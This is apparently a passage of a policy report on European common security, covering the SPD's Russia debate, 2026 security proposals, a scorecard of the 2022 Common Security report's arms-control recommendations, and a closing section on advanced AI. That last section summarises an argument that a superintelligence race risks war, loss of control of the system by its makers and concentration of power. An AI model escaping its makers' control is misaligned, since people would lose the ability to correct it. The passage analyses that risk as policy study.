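No large party had been more committed to common security than Germany's Social Democrats (SPD), the party of Egon Bahr and Willy Brandt. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) lists six principles of German policy towards the east after 1990, including that security in Europe is possible only with Russia and not against it, and that economic interdependence guarantees peace. German governments often pursued these two principles together, so it is easy to treat the failure of the gas trade as a failure of both.

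The party did not give up Bahr's formula immediately. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said at a commemorative event after the invasion that he still considered it true, according to DW's *SPD faces the ruins of its Russia policy*. The SPD's co-leader, Lars Klingbeil, was more doubtful and asked whether the party should have judged the invasion of Georgia, the annexation of Crimea and Russian contract killings in London and Berlin differently.

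In January 2023 the SPD executive answered him in *Sozialdemokratische Antworten auf eine Welt im Umbruch* (2023). The paper calls it a mistake to have assumed that closer economic ties would make Russia more democratic and stable. It says Germany should have prepared for a different relationship with Russia after the war in Georgia, or after the annexation of Crimea at the latest. Until Russia changes fundamentally, the paper argues, Europe will have to organise its security "vor Russland" (protection from Russia). The executive kept a common security order as a long-term goal, on the condition that Russia wants one again and accepts its basic rules. It also continued to support nuclear arms control and no-first-use initiatives.

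Another party paper followed in March. SPD's *For a shared Social Democratic security policy in Europe* (2023) expects Europe to organise its security "without Russia for the foreseeable future". It also promises a "common security architecture for Europe", using "common" to describe a relationship between allies, though the word had once described one between adversaries. By this architecture it means a larger European contribution to NATO, more German soldiers in Lithuania and German air defence systems in Poland.

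The party's left wing objected. Forum DL21's *Entwurf Friedensantrag* (2023), a draft motion for the party congress, called for a new policy of détente and common security, and cited the negotiations between Kennedy and Khrushchev that ended the Cuban missile crisis. But in December the congress approved a foreign policy paper that called the old approach to Russia an error, according to DW. Ukrainska Pravda's *Germany's Social Democrats say their previous policy on Russia was a mistake* (2023) reports that Rolf Mützenich, who led the party's members of parliament and belonged to its left wing, admitted he had "completely underestimated" Putin's imperial thinking.

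The change was less complete than the vote suggests. In the same month Michael Roth, a prominent critic of the party's old Russia policy, lost his place in its leadership bodies. By March 2024 leading Social Democrats were speaking of freezing the war. *The party of peace* (2024), an analysis from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, attributes this mainly to electoral calculation, because the party was polling at 15 per cent and wanted to distinguish itself from more hawkish rivals.

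#### The manifesto of June 2025

Mützenich returned to the subject in June 2025, after the SPD had lost the chancellorship and become the junior partner in conservative chancellor Friedrich Merz's government. He, the member of parliament Ralf Stegner and others published a manifesto on securing peace in Europe. It had 120 initial signatories, according to Moegling's *Zum gesellschaftlichen Umgang mit dem Friedens-Manifest von 120 SPD-Mitgliedern*. In *Gibt es eine englische Version des Friedenmanifests?*, Stegner answered a reader's request with the English translation, which calls common security "the only responsible path" to prevent war. He described the manifesto as only a contribution to debate at the party congress.

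| Subject | SPD papers, 2023 | Manifesto, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with Russia | No normal relations while Putin's government pursues imperial aims | A gradual return to détente and cooperation |
| Common security | A long-term goal that depends on change in Russia | The guiding policy now, beginning with small steps |
| Ukraine | Military and other aid, so that Ukraine can negotiate from strength | A rapid end to the killing through more diplomacy |
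| Military spending | 2 per cent of GDP and a special fund of €100 billion | No fixed share of GDP, and no justification for 3.5 or 5 per cent |
| Nuclear arms | Support for no first use and for the New START treaty | The same, and no new American intermediate-range missiles in Germany |

The signatories wanted Germany to have armed forces able to defend the country, and Europe to be able to protect itself without the United States. They proposed starting cautiously, with diplomatic contacts and technical cooperation on matters such as disaster relief. Talks with Russia about a new European order would come after the fighting stopped.

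Other passages are weaker. The manifesto calls it a "dangerous misconception" to regard common security as illusory, because no responsible alternative exists. But the lack of a responsible alternative does not make common security achievable if Russia refuses it. The signatories also write that NATO's European members already have a significant conventional advantage over Russia, even without American forces. Europe may have more troops and weapons, but Graham had judged in 2024 that European forces could not operate effectively without American direction and material support.

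The most contentious question was responsibility for the war. The manifesto calls Russia's war illegal but says the West had also eroded the European order beforehand. It names NATO's intervention in Serbia, the invasion of Iraq and the American withdrawal from arms control agreements, but not the war in Georgia or the annexation of Crimea. It calls for a "differentiated analysis" instead of one-sided blame. The German original, SPD-Friedenskreise's *Friedenssicherung in Europa durch Verteidigungsfähigkeit, Rüstungskontrolle und Verständigung* (2025), opens by referring to "the Russian war against Ukraine", while the English version uses the stronger "war of aggression".

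A commentary in Social Europe's *Navigating Uncertainty* took the manifesto to mean that the West had provoked Putin. The signatories do not say this outright, but their choice of examples encourages that reading. The Institute of Europe in Moscow, which Alexey Gromyko directed when he joined the 2022 project, instead linked the manifesto to a pan-European order based on "the principle of indivisibility". The manifesto does not use that term, but it calls for an order that all sides accept and respect.

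The reaction at home was mostly hostile. Merz avoided criticising the initiative directly but said he expected the government to remain "fully united" on the war, according to UNITED24 Media's *German Chancellor Urges Unity After SPD Politicians Call for Talks With Russia*. The Social Democratic defence minister, Boris Pistorius, called the manifesto a "denial of reality", according to Particle News' *SPD leadership dismisses push for Russia talks ahead of congress*. Agnieszka Brugger of the Greens dismissed its call for negotiations as "wishful thinking" that would not stop a ruthless imperialist, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), which opposes arming Ukraine. Moegling defended the signatories and saw their treatment as a symptom of a democratic crisis in a society that believes it is on the eve of war. Some Swedish critics of NATO had made a similar complaint in 2022.

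Klingbeil replied at the party congress in late June that being a party of peace meant something different in 2025 than in the 1980s, because "Putin is not Gorbachev". The leader of Bahr's own party was now making the argument about revisionist states. OSW's *Germany*, an account of the congress, mentions no vote on the manifesto. The delegates did adopt a motion against resuming gas deliveries through the Nord Stream pipelines.

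They also re-elected Klingbeil with only 64.9 per cent, although he had no opponent. According to OSW, this was partly a protest against his support for Ukraine, but also against the party's election defeat and the power he had gathered afterwards. The vote is therefore a poor measure of support for the manifesto, which had no visible effect on party policy that summer. In September, its supporters in the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis (2025), a peace group that Stegner co-chairs, issued a statement that endorsed support for Ukraine's defence, especially air defence, and asked for more diplomacy. The SPD has announced a new basic programme, which will give both sides another occasion to argue about Russia.

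### Europe's security order in 2026

Analysts still disagreed widely in two papers from February 2026. Both papers followed a 28-point American-Russian peace plan, a 20-point Ukrainian one and talks among the three governments in Abu Dhabi. Sauer saw a good chance of an agreement and wanted Europe to prepare a collective security organisation, possibly an upgraded OSCE, with both Russia and Ukraine as members. Under this proposal, NATO and the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO) would dissolve. Löjdquist thought peace was no closer, because Russia still wanted political control of Ukraine and would not be satisfied with territory.

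Sauer argues for collective security rather than common security. He says its success requires, among other conditions, that no major state is revisionist and that all members trust each other to follow the rules. He leaves open whether Russia and Ukraine could meet these conditions, so his proposal may be unworkable for now by his own criteria.

Sauer's historical argument has a similar problem. He observes that peace lasted after 1815 and 1945, when the victors included the loser in the new order, but not after 1918 or 1989, when they did not. In 1815 and 1945, however, the government that had fought the war fell before the victors brought the country back in. A restored monarchy had replaced Napoleon in France, and in Germany the Nazi government was gone and the Allies occupied the country. Sauer does not expect a total defeat of Russia.

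Most other proposals leave Russia outside, at least at first. Sinikukka Saari of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs writes that cooperative security has shrunk to an internal order among like-minded European states. She attributes this to Russia's aggression and, more recently, to the alienation of the United States. She thinks shared norms need defending, and expects Europe to do so by military means as a last resort.

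Richard Whitman, a British political scientist, proposes an institution that would suit this smaller order. His paper for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, *Forging European Strategic Unity* (2026), calls for a European Security Council of EU members, Britain, Norway, Ukraine and possibly Turkey. Neither NATO nor the EU includes all of these countries, and NATO also ties its members to Washington. Governments could start the council informally, without a treaty, and make it more formal in the second or third year.

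| Proposal | Russia's place | NATO's place |
|---|---|---|
| Sauer | Member of a collective security organisation after a peace agreement | Dissolves, as does the CSTO |
| Yudin and Budraitskis | Member of an all-European organisation, under a future government | Remains until nobody needs it |
| Graham | Outside, but a partner in arms control and consultation later | Remains, with a stronger European part |
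| Löjdquist | An adversary for Europe to contain and counter | Remains a main channel for European strategy |
| Whitman | Not among the proposed members | Remains, with the new council alongside it |

Whitman wants the council to manage different perceptions of threat through regular dialogue. Central and eastern Europeans worry most about Russia, for example, while southern Europeans pay more attention to instability around the Mediterranean. The Palme Commission had recommended that enemies discuss their fears, but the members of this council would be partners. Europe would still need another way to deal with Russia, with which it shares the danger of nuclear war.

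Graham would eventually add arms control and consultation with Moscow to a strong defence. Löjdquist thinks a new cold war is probably the best available outcome, which would return Europe to the kind of situation the Palme Commission wrote for. They differ from Gehring mainly on when to start arms control and talks with Moscow. Under what Gehring calls "progressive minimalism", governments would separate nuclear arms control from the war and begin with the most dangerous and error-prone weapons, such as short- and medium-range nuclear missiles. If both sides cut these equally, he argues, neither becomes less safe relative to the other, and Ukraine loses nothing. Löjdquist sees a risk in the contact itself. He sees signs that governments are beginning to treat Russia's aggression as normal, including a visit to Moscow by the OSCE's leaders and the idea of appointing a European contact for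 talks with Putin.

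## What became of the recommendations by the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, governments had carried out few of the 2022 report's recommendations. The table lists 17 of its proposals, from all four groups, with a rating for each. "Achieved" means governments adopted the text or held the meeting the report recommended, and "partly achieved" means they did some of this. "Stalled" means they agreed on nothing of substance. "Reversed" means they accepted fewer limits, or spent more on arms, than in April 2022.

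| Proposal | Verdict | Main event | Who refused or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit automated nuclear command | Partly achieved | US–China statement, November 2024; UN resolution, December 2025 | Russia, the United States, France and Britain voted against the resolution |
| Prohibit autonomous weapons | Stalled | Mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, November 2026 | Russia and the United States |
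| Prohibit attacks on early-warning satellites | Stalled | UN resolution against one kind of anti-satellite test, December 2022 | Russia and China |
| Strengthen the Outer Space Treaty | Stalled | UN votes, December 2025 | The United States and Israel, among others |
| Ban cyber attacks on nuclear command | Stalled | No known agreement | No formal refusal |
| Limit hypersonic missiles | Reversed | The treaty that counted one Russian type expired, February 2026 | The United States declined to keep its limits |
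| Resume US–Russian and US–Chinese strategic talks | Stalled | Promise of a dialogue without a date, November 2026 | All three at different times |
| Restore arms control treaties and resume reductions | Reversed | New START expired, February 2026 | The United States declined to keep its limits |
| Moratorium on intermediate-range missiles in Europe | Reversed | Russia dropped its own moratorium, August 2025 | NATO, then Russia |
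| Bring the nuclear test ban into force | Reversed | Russia withdrew its ratification, November 2023 | Russia, the United States, China and others |
| Join or engage with the treaty banning nuclear weapons | Partly achieved | 74 parties by October 2025 | All nuclear-armed states |
| Cut military spending by 2 per cent a year | Reversed | Spending rose 9.4 per cent in 2024 | Most large military powers |
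| Helsinki II in 2025 | Stalled | Anniversary conference, July 2025 | No agreement among OSCE members |
| Special UN session on disarmament in 2023 or 2024 | Stalled | No session | No agreement on a date |
| Declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas | Achieved | Dublin, November 2022 | Russia, China, India and Israel |
| World Social Summit in 2025 | Achieved | Doha, November 2025 | None of importance to the outcome |
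| More authority for the UN General Assembly | Partly achieved | Automatic debate after each veto, April 2022 | No vote |

By a stricter standard, the recommendation on automated nuclear command could be counted as stalled, because no nuclear-armed state has accepted a binding rule. But two rival states made a promise on the subject, which is more than they did about cyber attacks or satellites.

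### Human control of nuclear decisions

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". At the time, their governments were in dispute over Taiwan and trade. Neither side gave up much by agreeing, because a leader who let a machine order a launch would lose his own authority over the decision as well as alarm his rival. Each government therefore has a reason to keep its word even if it distrusts the other.

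The Lima statement is much narrower than the 2022 recommendation. It is a political promise with no inspections to verify it, and it covers only the final decision. Software could still sort the satellite data, assess whether an attack was under way and recommend a response to a president who had a few minutes to decide. The president would formally be in control, but might have no independent basis for rejecting the recommendation.

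France and Britain have a broader policy, which requires human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States had published nearly the same wording in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. The word "informing" extends human involvement to the warning and advice that reach the president before the decision.

Other countries then tried to turn these promises into a general demand. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications until governments eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which systems that use AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also warns that AI systems can malfunction,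 be hacked or hallucinate, and that they may shorten the time people have to act.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

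The resolution took note, with approval, of the Lima statement and of French and British policy, yet three of the four governments concerned voted against it and the fourth abstained. Scope may partly explain the American and Chinese positions, since human oversight of an entire communications system is a larger commitment than human control of one decision. It explains the French and British positions less well, because their own policy is already broad. They may have objected more to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals, or to a text that calls total elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. RSIS similarly links the vote to the nuclear states' resistance to outside regulation.

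The vote therefore means that nobody outside these governments has a recognised right to ask how they keep their promises, not that the governments want to automate nuclear launches. The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, where supporters can raise it again.

American policy changed more visibly on military AI in general. In 2024 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 165 to 2 for a resolution that encouraged states to address the risks of military AI, including arms races and miscalculation. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a successor by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Israel and Burundi joining the opponents. The successor only convened informal exchanges in Geneva, where governments would discuss possible next steps. The United States and Russia had also opposed it in committee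 in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### Autonomous weapons

The 2022 Common Security report called on governments to prohibit autonomous weapons outright. The UN General Assembly has voted by large majorities for work on the subject, but no resolution has contained a prohibition.

| General Assembly vote | In favour | Against | Abstentions |
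|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11, including China, Iran and Israel |
| December 2024 | 166 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15, including China, India, Israel, Poland and Ukraine |
| December 2025 | 164 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7, including China, Iran, Poland and Türkiye |

After the 2023 vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that several of the countries that had voted against or abstained, among them China, India, Israel and Türkiye, were investing heavily in military AI. Interest in the weapons explains some of the opposition, but the war in Ukraine also affected how countries voted. Human Rights Watch lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states among the countries that abstained in 2024. All of them had reason to fear Russia, and Ukraine was using drones against a larger army. A year later,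 Poland was the only one of the six that still abstained.

The United States moved the other way, voting against the resolution in 2025 after neither opposing it nor abstaining in 2023 and 2024.

The 2024 resolution led to informal talks in New York in 2025. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) presented them as an attempt to advance slow negotiations. The main forum remained the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Its parties have agreed on five protocols, each covering a type of weapon, and supporters hoped to add a sixth on autonomous weapons. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a text.

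In September 2026 an expert group of the convention agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons. The 2022 report had offered no definition. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by Geo News, called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, called the group's report heavily watered down.

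The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient.

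Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

| Stage | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Brackets around the main provisions, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
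| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", by consensus |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no reference to prohibitions |

According to Løvold, treaty supporters made most of these concessions to win over Russia and the United States, and Russia reportedly refused the word "negotiate" to the end. Løvold's employer campaigns for a treaty and the talks were private, so who objected to what is less certain than the final wording. Jurist and the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirm the outcome. An expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

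Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". The new mandate does go further than the previous one, which was to prepare elements of an instrument rather than the instrument itself. But a government that opposes binding rules gave up nothing by accepting the mandate, because it can still refuse such rules in 2028.

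Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. They would avoid the Russian and American veto, but the countries most likely to build the weapons would stay out. Wartime fears can also drive members out of such a treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they wanted mines for defence against Russia. That December, the General Assembly still voted 159 to 1 in favour of carrying out the treaty, with Russia against and 19 abstentions.

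### Satellites, cyber attacks and hypersonic missiles

Governments have not prohibited attacks on early-warning satellites, and came closest with a narrower rule on testing. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, scattering debris through orbits that other countries use. On 18 April 2022, three days before the 2022 report came out, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same promise, with Russia and China among those opposed.

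A promise not to test anti-satellite weapons makes them harder to develop and prevents tests from leaving debris in orbit. It does not ban the use of existing weapons or cover jamming, lasers or cyber attacks, which can disable a satellite without breaking it up.

Russia and China have their own proposal, a draft treaty they introduced in 2008. It would ban weapons in space and the use of force against objects there, including warning satellites. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 123 to 52 to urge work based on this draft. Opponents of such a treaty have long objected that it would not restrict missiles launched from the ground and that nobody could verify it. Each side has thus supported the restriction that would limit it less, although all three powers depend on their satellites to detect an attack.

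The votes on the broader space resolutions show wide agreement on principle. One against an arms race in outer space passed the same day by 177 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against and Ukraine abstaining. Another, on transparency and confidence-building, passed by 173 to 3. Neither specifies which weapons or activities should be illegal, so the 1967 treaty is unchanged. In April 2024 Russia had vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States suspected Russia of developing such a weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied.

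No government is known to have agreed with a rival to keep cyber attacks away from nuclear command systems. UN members have endorsed voluntary norms against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime, but these do not mention nuclear command and would not clearly apply in a war. No nuclear power has announced that it has separated its nuclear networks from its conventional ones. Rivals may have a secret understanding, or a state may have separated its networks without telling anyone. But the 2022 Common Security report aimed for restraint that rivals could rely on, which requires them to know about it.

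Limits on hypersonic missiles are weaker than in 2022. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, covered Russia's Avangard glider because Russia mounted it on an intercontinental missile. American inspectors were able to look at it in 2019. That limit ended when the treaty expired, and nobody has negotiated another. The two countries also lost a clause that forbade each side to interfere with the satellites the other used for verification. The clause was the closest the two powers had come to a legal ban on attacking each other's warning satellites.

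### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and had allowed inspections in both countries. Its fate does not support the simple claim that the war ended arms control.

The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments had tied arms control to other disputes, which Palme's commissioners had advised against. China did the same in July 2024, when it halted recently begun arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

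Even so, Russia said in 2023 that it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits and keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Without inspections, nobody could fully confirm that Russia was observing the limits, but they remained in place, at least on paper, through almost four years of war.

The New START limits ended on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing them while the two sides negotiated a replacement, but Donald Trump turned this down. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, writes in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump made no attempt to negotiate a successor before the treaty lapsed. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

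Russian accounts also blame Washington. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported six months after the expiry that there was no dialogue. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The United States made the final refusal, though Russia's eagerness deserves some scepticism because it had ended the inspections that would have made the limits trustworthy.

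The American reasoning has some merit. China had a much smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia but was expanding it, and a limit agreed with Russia alone would not restrain China. A US planner who expects to face two large nuclear rivals may want more weapons than one who faces only Russia, and Russia would respond to any increase. The Palme Commission developed its idea of parity for two alliances, and neither its report nor the 2022 report explains what parity among three rivals would be.

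The three presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The last reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The statement does not mention AI or human control of nuclear weapons, so Russia did not join the promise the United States and China made in Lima.

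Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders announced no arms control talks and no timetable, and said nothing about the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

Kimball calls the new dialogue useful but "woefully insufficient". In January 2022, the same three states, with France and Britain, had already used the sentence about nuclear war, and the 2022 report quoted it in its introduction. The January 2022 statement also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, which the Shenzhen text leaves out. The five powers already had a forum on nuclear matters, but Kimball says it had produced no tangible results on arms control since 2010. He proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing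 missiles and bombers, while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START.

### Missiles, nuclear tests and military spending

Russia had proposed a moratorium on intermediate-range missiles in Europe after the treaty on them collapsed in 2019. NATO did not find the offer credible because it believed Russia had already deployed such a missile. The 2022 report nevertheless adopted the idea as a first step towards restoring the treaty. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced plans to station American long-range conventional missiles in Germany. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry declared that Moscow no longer felt bound by its moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

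This is close to a textbook security dilemma, since each government could describe its missiles as a response to the other's. But Russia also used the Oreshnik in its war of aggression against Ukraine, and that use was not a precaution against NATO.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China signed it but never ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which Putin justified as putting Russia on the same footing as the United States. In October 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions. Both steps made it easier for rivals to suspect that a nuclear explosion would follow, even though neither step required one.

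Military spending moved furthest from what the report had proposed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that world spending rose, after inflation, by 6.8 per cent in 2023 and 9.4 per cent in 2024, when it reached about $2.7 trillion. Spending therefore grew by about 17 per cent over two years, whereas the proposed annual cuts of 2 per cent would have lowered it by about 4 per cent. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to a target of 5 per cent of national income for defence and related spending by 2035, so European budgets will probably continue to rise.

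More states joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state did. By 10 October 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had become parties. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 119 to 45 to call on the remaining states to join. Each new party slightly strengthens the norm against nuclear weapons, but a country that never had them does not make a nuclear-armed rival safer by renouncing them.

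### Conferences and declarations

Recommendations to hold a meeting or issue a statement were more successful. In Dublin on 18 November 2022, more than 80 states, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, endorsed a declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. They promised to restrict their use of such weapons, or refrain from it, "as appropriate", in towns where this could be expected to harm civilians. Neither Russia nor Ukraine signed, and Russia went on bombarding Ukrainian cities.

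The World Social Summit that the report recommended for 2025 took place in Doha that November and ended with a political declaration on poverty, work and social inclusion. It did not create the global fund for social protection or the binding supply-chain treaty that the report called for in the same recommendation.

Finland held a conference in Helsinki on 31 July 2025 for the OSCE's anniversary. It commemorated the 1975 Helsinki Final Act but did not open negotiations on a second agreement. The UN General Assembly did not hold a special session on disarmament in 2023 or 2024. It held three such sessions between 1978 and 1988, and still relies on the final document of the first, which it recalled in resolution 80/23.

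The General Assembly gained a little authority over security on 26 April 2022, five days after the report's launch, when it decided to hold a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto in the Security Council. The debate exposes the member to criticism but does not overturn the veto. In Shenzhen the three presidents also promised to reform the UN, but they did not mention the Assembly or their own vetoes.

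### Did the report contribute?

On the available evidence, none of these events can be traced to the 2022 report. Ireland had been leading the work on explosive weapons since 2019. Guterres proposed the social summit in September 2021 in *Our Common Agenda*, which the report cites. Liechtenstein had prepared the veto resolution long before the report appeared, and the resolution was adopted five days after the launch, too soon to be a result of it. Discussions of autonomous weapons in Geneva had been going on for years when the project began.

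The preamble of resolution 80/23 lists the earlier UN documents and national statements on which it builds, and the 2022 report is not among them. Nor does the report appear in accounts of the 2026 review conference, where the pressure came from the seven sponsoring states, the Red Cross, Guterres and campaign groups. This does not rule out influence, because diplomats do not record everything they read and the report's sponsors belong to networks that lobbied for some of the same things. The International Trade Union Confederation, one of those sponsors, had its own access to international talks on labour and social policy. It may have helped to advance the social summit, but it would have done so through the influence it already had as a large union federation before it sponsored the report.

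The 2022 Common Security report mostly endorsed proposals that were already in circulation. Later events that match its recommendations are therefore weak evidence of its influence, and the recommendations that failed were not failures of this report in particular.

### Which kinds of proposal did better?

One would expect narrow measures that serve each side's own interest to do better than general disarmament. The Lima statement is consistent with this, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants a machine to start a nuclear war. So are Russia's 2023 promises to keep giving notice of missile launches and to respect New START's limits while it was fighting in Ukraine. The recommendations to cut military spending annually and end nuclear modernisation made no progress.

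Several cases do not fit this pattern well. Warning satellites and nuclear command networks are the clearest examples of things every nuclear power wants to protect, yet there is no agreement on either. Keeping New START's limits for another year would have been a narrow step that required little of either side and left both arsenals intact, but the United States refused. The social summit and the declaration on explosive weapons succeeded although they did little to reassure nuclear rivals.

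These results depended more on how much a government had to give up. The Lima statement on human control described what both governments intended to do anyway. The signatories in Dublin kept their weapons and much of their discretion over using them, and they did not need Russia's signature. A ban on attacking satellites or command networks would take away an option that commanders might want in a conventional war, even though their own side would be safer if nobody had it. Verification adds to the difficulty, because a state might gain an advantage by secretly preparing a cyber attack, whereas it would endanger itself by breaking its promise on human control.

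Few agreements between rivals limited what they could do and also survived the war. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought survived, but Russia invaded Ukraine within two months of reaffirming it in January 2022, while making nuclear threats. New START limited the US and Russian arsenals and outlasted most other cooperation, but its limits eventually lapsed.

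The American votes on AI are harder to explain by the obligations involved or by American interests, because neither changed much between 2024 and 2025. The resolutions were non-binding in both years. The administration in Washington did change, and the new one objected even to non-binding texts on autonomous weapons and military AI. Its term runs until January 2029, so it will still be in office when the expert group is due to finish its work in 2028. Even if the United States changed its position, Russia could block a protocol on its own.

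## Can common security work for advanced AI?

The 2022 report discussed AI in weapons but not general-purpose models, so applying common security to advanced AI requires going back to the reasoning behind the idea. Egon Bahr argued that nobody could win a nuclear arms race because each side would still be able to destroy the other. Applying common security to AI requires a similar premise, which is clearest for superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody would win a race to build one if the leading country would probably lose control of it or provoke a war before finishing it. Common security has much less to offer if that country would instead gain lasting military dominance.

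### Who makes the argument

The 2022 report seems to have had no influence on the debate about advanced AI. No prominent proposal appears to cite it or build on the Palme Commission, although such proposals often borrow from the history of nuclear arms control. Some authors have made much the same argument without calling it common security.

One of them is Thomas Greminger, a former secretary general of the OSCE who now directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (August 2026), he argued that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that this shared instinct for self-preservation could make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails. In his view, Washington and Beijing may only need to perceive the same threat. He mentions neither Palme nor common security. He supports a "Global Compact on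 Extreme AI Risk", under which states would agree on definitions of the worst risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together.

His precedents are less encouraging than he suggests. Governments cooperated to protect the ozone layer and recently agreed on a cybercrime convention and a treaty to protect the oceans, but none of these required a great power to give up something that might win it a war. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and the United States and Russia let their last limits on those lapse in February 2026, although both understood the danger.

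Some safety measures do not require an agreement, because each country has its own reasons to adopt them whatever the other does. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points out that both countries are moving towards testing models before release. In June, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain new models. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extremely dangerous capabilities.

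Rivals can also share some of their research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, compares this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety, because some safety advances give a competitor very little advantage. These advances can be hard to identify, since a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful to an army.

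Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, come closest to Bahr's reasoning. They start from two assumptions that people who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually make. The first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman then argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating, for three reasons:

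- **War:** A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its power to retaliate has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is complete. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, because a project of this size is hard to hide.
- **Loss of control:** A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also overwhelm its own makers. Only a very sudden leap in ability would produce such a lead, and a sudden leap leaves little time to develop controls.
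- **Concentration of power:** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

### A race as a problem of trust

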